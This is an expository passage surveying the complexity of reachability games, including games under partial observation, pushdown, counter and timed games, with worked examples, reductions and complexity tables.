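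Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that this problem is EXPTIME-complete if the agent can see the state after every action. The hardness proof is a reduction from Stockmeyer and Chandra's game G4. Rintanen (2004) gave a more direct hardness proof in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* by simulating alternating Turing machines. The planner has a separate action for each possible next step at an existential state, but only one action at a universal state, which can lead to any of the next steps.

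Planners usually treat the effects as random and accept a plan that wins almost surely (with probability 1) rather than surely, such as rolling a die until it shows six. This would spoil the reduction, because a machine that loops does not accept, but a plan that leaves the same loop with probability 1 would count as a success.

Rintanen adds a counter to rule this out. If the original problem has n variables, there are 2^n states, and a plan without loops never needs to visit one of them twice. The counter takes n + 1 more variables (212 for the machine with 211), every action increases it by one, and the goal becomes unreachable once the counter reaches 2^n. Any plan that succeeds must now reach the goal within this limit against every sequence of effects, so random effects are as hard to plan for as effects chosen by an opponent.

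### Games that must end soon

The games above can last for exponentially many moves. If the rules limit play to polynomially many moves, the problem is in PSPACE even when the arena is exponentially large, because we can use the same search through the lines of play that solved the formula game with Verifier and Falsifier.

Several games from the previous sections come in both forms:

| Game | Without a limit | With a polynomial limit |
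|---|---|---|
| Checkers on an n × n board | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete, if the number of moves between captures is limited |
| Cops and Robbers | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete, on graphs without cycles |
| Non-deterministic planning | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete, if plans take polynomially many steps |

In Hex and Othello, each move fills an empty space, so the board itself sets the limit, and both games are PSPACE-complete.

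Geography also has a limit on the number of moves. Two players take turns moving a token along the edges of a directed graph, erasing each vertex once the token leaves it. A player who cannot move loses. In the children's game, the vertices are place names, and an edge leads from each name to those that start with its last letter. A position includes the set of erased vertices, so there can be exponentially many positions, but a game on a graph with n vertices lasts fewer than n moves.

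Geography is PSPACE-hard because the formula game can be encoded as a Geography graph. The graph starts with a chain of diamonds, one for each variable, and the player who sets the variable moves left for true or right for false. After the last diamond, Falsifier moves to a clause and Verifier moves from there to one of its literals. The literal has an edge back to the matching side of its diamond. If the literal is true, the token has already visited that side, so Falsifier is stuck and Verifier wins. If the literal is false, Falsifier moves to that side. The only move from there is to the bottom of the diamond, which the token has already visited, so Verifier is stuck.

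More generally, Chandra and colleagues also proved that alternating machines with polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Any computation with polynomial memory can be turned into a short game. Suppose a machine runs for 2^60 steps, and Reach claims that it ends in a certain configuration. Reach names the configuration at the halfway point, and Avoid picks which half to dispute. After 60 such rounds, the dispute is about a single step, which the rules can check.

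This shortcut doesn't work in the checking game for EXPTIME, because a machine that runs in exponential time may use exponentially many cells, so Reach cannot write down the configuration at the halfway point. Reach can only make claims about single cells, and each round goes back just one step of the computation, so the game lasts as many rounds as the machine has steps.

The lower bound for these shorter games is conditional, like every PSPACE-hardness result, and nobody has proved that they are easier than the unlimited versions.

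The "superko" rule, used in Go in the United States and New Zealand, forbids any move that recreates an earlier board. Go under this rule is therefore geography on the graph of all boards, an arena with a succinct description. A play can last exponentially long, and whether a move is legal depends on the whole play so far. For general games of this kind, the complexity again rises by one exponential, from PSPACE to EXPSPACE. Robson proved that versions of G1, G2 and G3 with such a rule are EXPSPACE-complete.

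It is unclear whether Go itself becomes this hard. In 2012, Demaine reported only that Go with superko is PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE. In Robson's EXPTIME-hard positions, only the kos change, and either player can reverse a change to a ko, so the graph of boards is undirected. Geography on an undirected graph takes time polynomial in the size of the graph. This graph is exponentially large, so Robson's positions stay in EXPTIME even with superko and don't settle the question.

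## What if the controller cannot see the whole state?

A controller's sensors rarely report the whole state. A thermometer gives only a range for the temperature, and a program can read the variables it shares with another program but not the other program's private ones. In a game of partial observation, every vertex has a label, several vertices may share a label, and Reach sees only the label of the vertex the token is on. Reach knows the arena, and we first assume that Avoid sees everything.

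Reach cannot choose an edge without knowing where the token is, so each edge now has the name of an action. In each move, Reach names an action, and Avoid moves the token along an edge with that name. Every vertex has at least one edge for every action. Reach must name the same action after any two histories with the same sequence of labels and actions. The target vertices have their own label, which gives Reach no advantage because the game ends when that label appears.

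### Guessing a hidden bit

The following arena is a smaller version of an example in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007). Avoid hides a bit, Reach guesses it, and a wrong guess restarts the round.

| Vertex | Label | Edges for "guess 0" | Edges for "guess 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | hidden 0, hidden 1 | hidden 0, hidden 1 |
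| hidden 0 | hidden | won | start |
| hidden 1 | hidden | start | won |
| won | won | won | won |

If Reach can see the whole state, it wins in the first round. Otherwise the game is not determined, meaning that neither player has a strategy that is sure to win. As in the snowball fight, each player can beat any fixed strategy of the other by predicting its choices.

Reach can again guess by tossing a coin. Each guess is right with probability ½, so Reach wins within ten rounds with probability 1,023/1,024 and eventually with probability 1. Any game with simultaneous moves can take this form if Avoid moves first and the label hides the move from Reach.

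### Belief sets

Reach can still narrow down where the token is. Its belief set contains every vertex where the token might be, given the labels and actions so far. At the start this is just the initial vertex. After each move, Reach updates the belief set B in two steps:

1. Collect every vertex that an edge with the chosen action's name leads to from some vertex in B.
2. Keep only those that carry the label Reach now sees.

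John Reif's subset construction turns these belief sets into the vertices of a new arena. At each one, Reach chooses an action, and Avoid chooses which of the possible labels appears next. The target consists of the belief sets that lie inside T. Both players see everything in the new game, so the attractor algorithm solves it.

In the guessing game, the belief set after Avoid's first choice is {hidden 0, hidden 1}. Either guess can lead to {won} or back to {start}, and Avoid chooses {start}. The attractor of {won} therefore contains only {won}, which confirms that Reach has no sure win.

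The construction is more useful in a game from Doyen and Raskin's chapter in Apt and Grädel (2011), *Lectures in Game Theory for Computer Scientists*. Three coins lie on a table, two heads up and one tails up. Reach cannot see the coins but hears how many show heads. It names a coin to flip, and wins if all three show heads (HHH) but loses if all three show tails (TTT). Reach has a sure win in five flips:

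| Belief set | Flip coin | Belief set if Reach has not yet won |
|---|---|---|
| HHT, HTH, THH | 1 | TTH, THT |
| TTH, THT | 1 | HTH, HHT |
| HTH, HHT | 2 | HTT |
| HTT | 2 | HHT |
| HHT | 3 | (Reach has won) |

The second flip only undoes the first, but flipping any other coin might produce TTT. Reach also needs memory here, because it hears "two heads" before the first, third and fifth flips and flips a different coin each time.

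An arena in which 40 vertices share a label can have 2^40 − 1 belief sets with that label, about a trillion. The attractor algorithm takes time linear in the size of the arena of belief sets, so the whole method takes time exponential in the size of the original arena, even though that arena is listed explicitly.

### Why the construction is correct

Reach has a sure win in the original game exactly when it wins the game on belief sets.

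Suppose first that Reach wins the game on belief sets. In the original game, Reach can compute the current belief set from its past observations and moves, and play the same strategy. The belief set eventually lies inside T. The token is always on some vertex of the belief set, so it is then on a target.

Suppose that Reach has a surely winning strategy in the original game. Reach can copy this strategy in the game on belief sets, because it depends only on labels and actions. Suppose Avoid could still keep the belief set out of T forever by choosing some infinite sequence of labels. Every vertex in the belief set after k moves is then the end of a k-move path in the original arena that shows these labels. None of these paths enters T, since the target's label never appears.

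The paths for all k form a tree, because removing the last move of a path leaves another path of the same kind. The tree is infinite, and each path has finitely many one-move extensions, so by König's lemma the tree contains an infinite branch. This branch is a play in which Reach follows its winning strategy but the token never enters T, which is a contradiction.

So far Avoid has seen everything, but limiting what it sees would not change whether Reach has a sure win. A sure win has to succeed against every sequence of moves by Avoid, including those Avoid could find only by luck. Chatterjee and Doyen, in *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games*, prove that if a strategy of Reach is not a sure win, Avoid can defeat it by looking only at the current vertex and the number of moves made.

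### A secret tape cell

The exponential time is unavoidable because the problem is EXPTIME-hard. Reif proved this, and Chatterjee and colleagues give the reduction in full. The reduction starts from an alternating Turing machine with polynomially many tape cells. The previous section turned such a machine into a game with one vertex for every configuration, which required a compact description. With partial observation, an explicit arena of polynomial size is enough.

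Each vertex records the machine's state, the position of the head, and the number and content of a single tape cell. Avoid picks this cell secretly at the start, and the labels never reveal it. As before, Reach chooses the machine's next step in existential states and Avoid chooses it in universal states. The possible steps depend on the symbol under the head, which the vertex usually doesn't record, so Reach has to announce it. If the head is on the secret cell and the announcement is false, the token moves to a dead end and Reach loses.

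Any cell might be the secret one, so a strategy in which Reach ever lies is not a sure win. If Reach never lies, it simulates the machine correctly and can win exactly when the machine accepts. Choosing moves at random doesn't help Reach, because Avoid can also pick the cell at random and catch any lie with positive probability. Deciding whether Reach can win with probability 1 is therefore EXPTIME-hard too.

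For the machine with 100 cells, 4 symbols and 16 states, there are 16 · 100 · 100 · 4 = 640,000 combinations, not counting some bookkeeping about the last step. The machine has about 3 × 10^63 configurations. Belief sets can represent all of them because each set contains one vertex for every possible secret cell, and together these vertices give the contents of the whole tape.

If the arena also has a compact description, that description and the controller's partial view each add an exponential blowup. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) shows that the problem is then complete for doubly exponential time.

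Two restrictions bring the explicit problem down to PSPACE. In the first, the arena has no cycles except loops at the end. A play then lasts at most n moves, so an algorithm can search the lines of play and store only the current belief sets. Chatterjee and Doyen use the formula game to prove that this case is PSPACE-complete. Avoid secretly picks one clause at the start, so Reach has to make every clause true.

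In the second, Reach is blind: all vertices outside the target look the same. A strategy is then a fixed list of actions, and finding a sure win means finding a path through the belief sets. An algorithm can guess the actions one at a time and remember only the current belief set, which takes n bits. *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif and Peterson, 1981) gives algorithms with the same bound for such "blindfold" games.

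### Antichains

An algorithm can sometimes solve the game without building every belief set. If Reach can win from a belief set, it can win from any smaller one, because it can play as if it knew less. The algorithm therefore needs to store only the largest winning belief sets, which form an antichain, meaning that none contains another.

In the coin game there are 16 possible belief sets after the start, and Reach wins from 14 of them. Five of the winning sets are enough to represent all 14, because the others are subsets of these five: the set of all three configurations with two heads, the three sets that each contain two of the configurations with one head, and the set containing only HHH.

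Like the attractor algorithm, the algorithm works backwards from the target. It adds a set B if some action guarantees that the next belief set is a subset of a stored set, and then deletes any stored set contained in another. In the coin game, it adds {HHT, HTH, THH} in the fifth round because flipping coin 1 leads either to HHH or into the stored set {TTH, THT}.

A single round can still take exponential time. For each label, the algorithm must choose which stored set to aim for, and it must combine these choices across all labels. Doyen and Raskin show that an efficient way to do this would also solve the independent set problem efficiently, and that problem is NP-complete.

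The antichain can also lack the information Reach needs to win. Suppose the token is on x or y, which Reach cannot tell apart. Action a moves it from x to y and leaves it on y, while action b moves it from y to the target and leaves it on x. Reach wins by playing a and then b. But the algorithm deletes {y} when it adds {x, y}, and the only action stored for {x, y} is a, so Reach would repeat a forever. The algorithm can avoid this by storing each set's rank and deleting a subset only if its rank is no better. For some families of games, the antichain has polynomial size but every winning strategy needs exponential memory.

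The first experiments tested antichains on automata. A nondeterministic automaton reads a word, may have several possible next states at each letter, and accepts if at least one run ends in an accepting state. It accepts every word exactly when a blind Reach cannot find a word after which no run is in an accepting state. In 2006, De Wulf, Doyen, Henzinger and Raskin compared the antichain method with the explicit subset construction on random automata, and the antichain method was several orders of magnitude faster on the hard ones.

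### Playing at random

The game on belief sets gives the wrong answer for almost-sure winning. In the guessing game, it lets Avoid choose between {won} and {start} after hearing the guess, which amounts to changing the hidden bit. This gives Avoid no advantage against a strategy without randomness, since Avoid could have predicted the guess anyway. But Avoid cannot predict a coin toss, so being able to change the bit afterwards helps against a randomized strategy.

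Chatterjee and colleagues correct this by using pairs of a belief set and the token's true vertex. Avoid must commit to the true vertex, and Reach's choice may depend only on the belief set. Their algorithm works much like the one for almost-sure winning with simultaneous moves, except that an action is safe only if it always leads to a remaining pair from every pair with the same belief set. In the guessing game, "guess 0" wins if the true vertex is "hidden 0" and "guess 1" wins if it is "hidden 1". Both guesses are safe, so the algorithm deletes only pairs that Reach need not visit, and the resulting strategy is the coin toss.

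Randomness also helps in a harder version of the coin game, where Avoid may swap the other two coins after each flip. Reach has no sure win, but it can flip a random coin and, if that doesn't win, flip the same coin again, which restores two heads without risking TTT. Reach has a 1/3 chance of winning in each such pair of flips, so its chance of winning within twenty flips is above 98%.

The time is quadratic in the number of pairs, and so exponential in the size of the arena. The next table combines the results that Chatterjee and Doyen survey with those listed in *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012).

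| Reach wants to win | Only Reach lacks full sight | Both players lack it |
|---|---|---|
| surely | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| with some positive probability | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired | undecidable | undecidable |
| with at least a given probability | undecidable | undecidable |

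The ordinary attractor algorithm solves the problem in the P-complete entry. If Reach always picks an action at random, it has some chance of picking the right one every time, so it wins with positive probability from every vertex where it could force a win if it could see the whole state. From any other vertex, an Avoid that sees everything can keep the token away from the target forever.

When both players see only part of the state, a weaker form of determinacy still holds. *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides* (2008) proves that either one player can win with probability 1, or each player can guarantee a positive probability of winning.

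The table assumes that Reach sees which action its own coin toss selected. A controller might instead pass the probabilities to a separate device and never learn which action was chosen. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) shows that belief sets are then no longer enough to win with probability 1. If only Reach cannot see the whole state, exponential memory still suffices and the problem remains EXPTIME-complete. If neither player can, the memory Reach needs may grow faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials. This refuted earlier papers' claims that exponential memory was enough.

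### Why the winning probability is undecidable

If the game includes chance, it is undecidable whether a player with partial observation can reach the target with probability at least ½, even when Avoid has no choices.

The difficulty is that a probability can store an unlimited amount of information. Suppose a blind Reach has two actions, "0" and "1", and the token is on A or B. Action "1" leaves a token on A where it is and moves a token on B to A with probability ½. Action "0" leaves a token on B where it is and moves a token on A to B with probability ½. If p is the probability that the token is on A, action "0" changes p to p/2 and action "1" changes it to (1 + p)/2. Starting on B, the actions 1, 1, 0 give ½, ¾ and 3/8, which is 0.011 in binary. The digits are the actions in reverse order, so p records the entire history. The belief set is {A, B} after each of these moves and stays the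 same however many more follow. Undecidability proofs use such probabilities to compare strings of any length.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a game of this kind with one player and chance. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) identifies a class of POMDPs in which the best probability can at least be approximated. In this class, the current vertex, the action and the next label together determine the next vertex, so a player who once learns where the token is will always know its position afterward. The example with A and B is outside the class because Reach cannot tell from the labels whether the token has moved.

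### Several controllers with different views

Many systems have several controllers that share a goal, but each must act only on what it has observed through its own sensors. Gary Peterson and John Reif proved in 1979 that it is undecidable whether two such players can guarantee a win against one opponent, even if every position has a fixed size.

Here is a version of the argument. Take any Turing machine M and two controllers, A and B. Each has to recite M's run, one configuration after another, giving one symbol whenever the game asks for it. Neither can hear the other or notice when the game asks the other. At the start, the opponent secretly picks one of two tests:

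- In the equality test, the game asks both controllers for the same symbols and checks that the answers agree.
- In the successor test, the game first lets A recite one configuration alone and checks that it is M's starting configuration. From then on A is one configuration ahead of B, and the game checks that each configuration from A follows from the one B is reciting.

Each test compares only a few neighbouring symbols, so the arena is small. The controllers win if they output a halting configuration without failing a test.

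Neither controller knows which test is under way, so each must recite the same configurations in both. The successor test forces A's first configuration to be correct, and the equality test forces B's to match it. If B's configuration i is correct, the successor test forces A's configuration i + 1 to be correct, and the equality test again forces B's to match it. Both must therefore recite the true run of M, and they can win exactly when M halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts, so none can decide whether the controllers can win such a game.

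The subset construction fails here because A's belief set contains only possible positions of the game. A's best action also depends on what B will do, which depends on B's beliefs, including B's beliefs about A, and so on without end.

In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) posed the corresponding problem for reactive synthesis. Given a temporal logic specification and an architecture that lists the programs and the connections between them, the task is to construct all the programs. This is undecidable even for two programs that each receive their own input and cannot communicate.

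The problem becomes decidable if the controllers can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. Reif and Peterson then apply the subset construction once for each level of this order, and each application adds an exponential to the running time. For an explicit arena, one level takes exponential time, two levels take doubly exponential time, and so on. They also prove that for any arrangement of views that has no such order, some game is undecidable. For reactive programs, the decidable case is a chain along which information flows in one direction, and *Synthesizing distributed systems* extends this case to specifications about branching behaviour.

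Letting controllers share information can also help. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (Genest, Gimbert and colleagues, 2012) studies processes that exchange all their information about the past whenever they act together. If the communication links form a tree, the control problem is decidable, but the time needed is a tower of exponentials as high as the tree.

Limiting the length of play also removes the undecidability, because there are only finitely many strategies to try. According to *Constraint Logic*, team games with hidden information become NEXPTIME-complete if the number of moves is polynomially bounded. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) converts finite team games into ordinary two-player games with belief sets. A single player stands in for the team and, at each move, announces a prescription, which assigns an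 action to each thing a member might privately have seen. If a member may have seen any one of ten things and has two actions, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible prescriptions.

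## What if the system has a stack, a clock or a counter?

A compact description can represent a finite arena with 10^63 vertices, but many systems have infinitely many states. A recursive program can have any number of unfinished calls, a counter can grow without limit, and a clock passes through infinitely many values between one second and the next. These systems still have short descriptions, which an algorithm can take as input. An algorithm can find the winner in exponential time if the system has a stack or a set of clocks, but no algorithm can do so if it has two counters.

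### Recursive programs

When a program calls a procedure, it records on a stack where to resume, and it removes the record when the procedure returns. A pushdown game models this with a finite set of control states, each owned by Reach or Avoid, and a stack of symbols. The available moves depend only on the control state and the top symbol. A move leads to a control state and may push a symbol onto the stack or pop the top one. A vertex of the arena consists of a control state and the whole stack, which can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many vertices.

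Suppose two players, Reach and Avoid, take turns removing one or two plates from a stack, and whoever removes the last plate wins. Four control states are enough to model this game. In R1, Reach must remove a plate. In R2, Reach has removed one plate and may remove another or pass. A1 and A2 are the same for Avoid. When the stack is empty, Reach has won in R2 and A1 and has lost in R1 and A2.

The plates further down play no part until somebody removes the top one. All that matters about the top plate is which control state the play will be in when it comes off. Call a set E of control states an exit set if Reach can make sure that the play either reaches the target before the top symbol comes off, or is in a state of E when it does. These are the smallest exit sets in the example:

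| Control state | Smallest exit sets |
|---|---|
| R1 | {R2} |
| R2 | {A1} and {A2} |
| A1 | {A2} |
| A2 | {R1, R2} |

In A2, Avoid can remove another plate, which leads to R1, or pass, after which Reach has to remove the plate and ends up in R2. Reach can't control which of these happens, so the exit set needs both R1 and R2. In R2, Reach can choose, so there are two separate exit sets.

Reach wins from a control state with a given stack exactly when there is an exit set E such that Reach wins from every state in E once the top symbol is gone. We can therefore work upwards from the empty stack:

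| Plates | Reach wins from |
|---|---|
| 0 | R2, A1 |
| 1 | R1, R2 |
| 2 | R1, A2 |
| 3 | R2, A1 |

The row for three plates is the same as the row for none, so the rows repeat every three plates. When it is Reach's turn, Reach loses exactly when the number of plates is a multiple of three.

This table is a finite automaton that reads the stack from bottom to top and stores only the current row. With q control states, there are at most 2^q possible rows. A set of stacks is regular if some finite automaton recognises it, and Bertrand and colleagues show in this way that the winning region of every pushdown reachability game is regular.

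If a move pushes a new symbol, Reach first needs an exit set for the new symbol, and E must then be an exit set for the old symbol from every state in that set. The algorithm starts with no exit sets and keeps adding those that follow from the ones it already has, as in the attractor computation. With 20 control states and 5 stack symbols, there are 20 · 5 · 2^20, or about 105 million, combinations of state, symbol and set. The number of combinations is finite, so the algorithm must stop, but the total time is exponential. If Reach owns every control state, a strategy produces only one play, which removes the symbol in one particular state, so exit sets with a single state are enough and the time is polynomial.

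Ahmed Bouajjani, Javier Esparza and Oded Maler published another method in 1997, which represents sets of stacks by automata. It starts with an automaton for the target and adds transitions until no rule yields a new one. As *Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (2014) explains, the automaton never gains a state and can gain only exponentially many transitions.

Igor Walukiewicz proved that pushdown reachability games are also EXPTIME-hard. The stack can hold the whole history of an alternating Turing machine with n tape cells, which a control state cannot. Reach writes the machine's configurations onto the stack, one symbol at a time, and Avoid picks the next step whenever the machine is in a universal state. After any symbol, Avoid may object that it is wrong, and from then on the game only pops the stack. The symbols that determine the disputed one lie about n places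 further down, so the control state has to count to roughly n and remember a few symbols, which takes polynomially many states. Reach wins if the symbol was right and loses otherwise. This check replaces the secret tape cell that keeps Reach from cheating in games of partial observation.

Walukiewicz's *A landscape with games in the background* also describes stacks whose entries are themselves stacks, where one move can copy the entire topmost stack. Checking a μ-calculus formula, which amounts to solving a parity game, is k-EXPTIME-complete for stacks of level k, so each further level of nesting adds an exponential to the time bound.

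### Countdown games

If the stack has only one kind of symbol, as with the plates, a vertex is a control state and a number. A countdown game keeps such a number in a counter, which has a given starting value. It is played on a graph whose edges are labelled with positive amounts. At each vertex, Reach chooses an amount that labels an outgoing edge and is no larger than the counter. Avoid then picks one of the outgoing edges with that amount, and the counter falls by it. Reach wins if the counter hits exactly 0, and loses if it is above 0 and every outgoing edge has an amount larger than the counter.

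Here is an example with two vertices. From s, Reach may spend 3, and Avoid then picks s or u as the next vertex, or spend 5 and return to s. From u, Reach can only spend 5 and go to s. The table gives the winner for each value of the counter (R for Reach, – for Avoid):

| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at s | R | – | – | R | – | R | – | – | R | – | R | R |
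| at u | R | – | – | – | – | R | – | – | R | – | R | – |

Reach starts at s with 11, spends 3 and has 8 left. Avoid then picks s or u. From either one, Reach can spend 5, which leads to s with 3 left, and then spend the last 3.

Reach loses from s with the counter at 6, although 3 + 3 = 6. If Reach subtracts 3 first, Avoid picks u, where the counter is at 3 and the only amount available is 5. If Reach subtracts 5 first, the counter is at 1, and Reach loses from there too.

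Each column depends only on columns to its left, so filling in the table takes a few steps per column. But the input gives the counter in binary, so 60 binary digits can require about 10^18 columns. The table is the arena written out in full, so the attractor algorithm again takes exponential time.

*Model Checking Probabilistic Timed Automata with One or Two Clocks* (Jurdzinski, Laroussinie and Sproston, 2008) introduced countdown games and proved that they are EXPTIME-complete. Bertrand and colleagues later gave another proof by adapting the checking game for exponentially long computations, in which Reach names three earlier entries to support a claim and Avoid disputes one of them.

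A position in that game needed a step number and a cell number, but one counter can hold both if we number the entries row by row. In the table of the machine that adds 1, with a border column at each end, every row has six entries, so the entry for cell 3 at step 3 gets the number 3 · 6 + 3 = 21. The three entries before it have the numbers 14, 15 and 16, and the dispute moves to one of them when the counter falls by 7, 6 or 5. The vertex records only the symbols. In row 0 the counter equals the cell number, and Reach must subtract the number of a cell where the input contains the claimed symbol. If the claim is false, no such subtraction brings the counter to 0. For a run with 2^60 rows and columns, the numbers subtracted have only about sixty binary digits.

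In the original proof by Jurdzinski and colleagues, the counter instead stores the tape of an alternating machine, one digit per cell. Suppose the counter is 852,715 and its last four digits, 2715, are the tape. A step that changes the tape to 2385 subtracts 10,330 from the counter, which leaves 842,385. The extra 10,000 keeps the amount subtracted positive even when the new tape is a larger number, and the leading digits limit how long the machine may run.

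Reach has to declare the symbols around the machine's head, and Avoid may challenge one of them. To defend the claim that the second-to-last digit is 1, Reach has to pay off the whole counter digit by digit. It may choose any amount for every other digit, but for this one it has to pay 10. This ends at exactly 0 only if the digit really is 1. (The proof adds 10,000 to these payments too, so that none is zero.)

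### Counters that can also go up

If Reach may choose the starting value of a countdown game, the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete, according to *Countdown games, and simulation on (succinct) one-counter nets* (2020), so it needs exponential memory in the worst case. It becomes harder because, in the row-by-row proof, the starting value no longer limits the number of rows in advance. The table can therefore describe a machine that uses exponential memory and may run for doubly exponentially many steps.

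A one-counter game allows increases as well as decreases. How hard it is depends on how the rules write the changes:

- If each move changes the counter by at most one, the game is a pushdown game with a single stack symbol. Solving these games is PSPACE-complete. Olivier Serre proved the upper bound, which is that polynomial memory is enough.
- If the rules may contain changes such as "add 1,000,000" in binary, one move can stand for exponentially many moves of size one. Polynomial memory then turns into exponential memory. When *Reachability in succinct one-counter games* (2014) took up this case, researchers knew only that it was EXPTIME-hard and solvable in exponential space. Hunter then proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete.

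The countdown game with a free starting value gives a short proof of this hardness. We add a new first vertex where Reach can add 1 to the counter any number of times before the original game begins.

With two counters, reachability is undecidable, because two counters are enough to simulate any computer. Marvin Minsky showed that no algorithm can decide whether a program halts, even if the program can only add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, and test whether a counter is zero.

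Counter games have no test for zero, but Reach can still simulate a program that uses one, because no player may make a move that would take a counter below zero. If Reach claims that a counter is zero, Avoid may try to subtract 1 from it, and wins if the move is allowed. If Reach claims that the counter is not zero, Reach has to subtract 1 from it. Reach therefore has to simulate the program correctly, and wins exactly when the program halts.

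This proof relies on Avoid's moves changing a counter. Bertrand and colleagues also treat games in which only Reach's moves can change the counters and the target is a vertex of the graph, whatever the counter values. A larger counter never hurts Reach, because every move that was possible before is still possible. If Reach wins with the counters at 2 and 5, it also wins at 3 and 7. Dickson's lemma implies that such a winning region, though infinite, has only finitely many minimal elements. The attractor algorithm can store just these, and it stops after finitely many rounds. The problem is EXPTIME-complete for any fixed number of counters that is at least two, and 2EXPTIME-complete if the number is part of the input.

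If the target also requires all counters to be zero, the problem is undecidable again. Avoid can then answer a false claim that a counter is zero by moving to a vertex where Reach may lower every counter except that one.

### Clocks

A timed automaton is a finite graph with clocks that all run at the same speed. An edge may require a clock to satisfy a condition such as x ≤ 1, where the bound is a whole number, and may reset clocks to 0. In a timed game, some edges belong to Reach and some to Avoid. In each round, Reach announces how long it will wait and which edge it will then take. Avoid can let this happen or take one of its own edges at or before that time. A vertex of the arena consists of a location in the graph and the exact reading of every clock.

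Here is a slightly simplified version of an example by Bertrand and colleagues, with a single clock x that starts at 0:

| From | Player | Condition | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach | x ≤ 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Avoid | x < 1 | 3, and x restarts at 0 |
| 1 | Avoid | x > 1 | dead end |
| 2 | Reach | x ≥ 2 | target |
| 2 | Avoid | x < 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Reach | x ≤ 1 | 2 |

Reach should enter location 2 when x is exactly 1. Avoid can no longer interfere after that, and Reach waits one more time unit and moves to the target. If Avoid moves to location 3 beforehand, Reach waits there until x = 1 and then goes to location 2. Either way, Reach gets to the target in less than three time units.

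Clocks have infinitely many readings, but the rules cannot tell most of them apart. Consider two clocks with x = 0.3 and y = 1.6. With x = 0.1 and y = 1.2, the same conditions hold, and as time passes y will again get to 2 before x gets to 1. With x = 0.7 and y = 1.6, x will get to its next whole number first, which may make a different edge available. Two readings belong to the same region if they agree on three things:

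- the whole part of every clock;
- which clocks show an exact whole number;
- the order of the fractional parts.

Once a clock has passed the largest number in the rules, its exact reading no longer matters. From two readings in the same region, the players can make the same moves with slightly different waiting times, and the two plays stay in matching regions throughout. The same player therefore wins from both.

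The example has six regions: x = 0, between 0 and 1, x = 1, between 1 and 2, x = 2, and above 2. The attractor algorithm can work on pairs of a location and a region. It adds a pair if Reach can wait for a move into the set while Avoid, at every moment of the wait, has no move out of it. In general the number of regions is exponential, so the algorithm takes exponential time. The fractional parts of ten clocks, if all different, can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Solvers often combine many regions into a zone, a set described by bounds on the clocks and on the differences between them.

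Without an opponent, we only need to find a path through the regions. A region takes polynomially many bits to write down, so polynomial memory is enough, as it is for finding a path in a succinct graph. Rajeev Alur and David Dill, who introduced timed automata, proved the problem PSPACE-complete.

With an opponent, reachability in timed automata is EXPTIME-complete, and two clocks are enough for the hardness proof, which uses countdown games. Clock y is never reset, so it records the total subtracted from the counter so far. Clock x measures the time since the last subtraction. At each vertex of the countdown game, Reach chooses a number d without letting any time pass. When x = d, Avoid picks the next vertex and x is reset to 0. Every vertex also has an edge to the target that is open only when y equals the counter's starting value. Reach can therefore force a visit to the target exactly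 when it can bring the counter to 0 in the countdown game.

*Average-Time Games on Timed Automata* (2009) uses a similar reduction for games about the average time per move. Jurdzinski and colleagues found that a second clock has the same effect in timed systems where chance replaces Avoid. In these systems, questions about the probability of reaching a target are P-complete with one clock and EXPTIME-complete with two.

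Timed games are not always determined, meaning that sometimes neither player has a winning strategy. In the usual definition, both players announce their waiting times simultaneously, and the move with the shorter wait is played. Announcing simultaneously doesn't affect whether Reach has a winning strategy, since such a strategy must work even if Avoid knows it. But suppose that, while 0 < x < 1, Reach can move to the target and Avoid can move to a dead end. Whatever positive waiting time one player chooses, the other can choose a shorter one, so neither has a winning strategy.

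Avoid may even be able to block Reach forever by making infinitely many moves in a finite time, for example by waiting ½ a second, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on. Some definitions rule this out by making a player lose if they stop time from advancing this way.

### Clocks with prices

In a weighted timed game, each location also has a weight per unit of time and each edge a fixed weight, and Reach tries to get to the target with the smallest total. On a finite arena with nonnegative weights, an extension of Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best total that Reach can guarantee. In a game with one clock, it is decidable whether this value is below a given threshold. Patricia Bouyer, Samy Jaziri and Nicolas Markey proved in 2015 that the problem is undecidable with three clocks. The two-clock case stayed open until 2025, when *(Un)Decidability of Two-Clock Weighted Timed Games*, by Guilmant, Ouaknine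 and colleagues, proved that it is undecidable too, even if no weight is negative and every play ends within a fixed time.

Their proof again simulates a program with two counters, c and d. It stores both counters, together with the number n of steps so far, in a single clock reading:

x = 1 − 1/(2^c · 3^d · 5^n)

Initially x = 0. If the first step adds 1 to c, then n also rises by 1, so x must become 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, and Reach has to wait 0.9 time units. If the second step does the same, x becomes 0.99 and the wait is 0.09. The waits add up to less than one time unit, however long the program runs.

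If Reach waits for the wrong length of time, Avoid can end the game at a total that exceeds 64 by an amount proportional to the error. Reach can also leave the simulation at any time for a total of 64 + (1 − x). If the program runs forever, Reach can simulate it long enough to bring the total as close to 64 as desired. If the program halts, Reach has to leave by the time it halts or wait for the wrong length of time, and either way the total stays above 64 by some fixed amount. Deciding whether the value is at most 64 would therefore decide whether the program halts.

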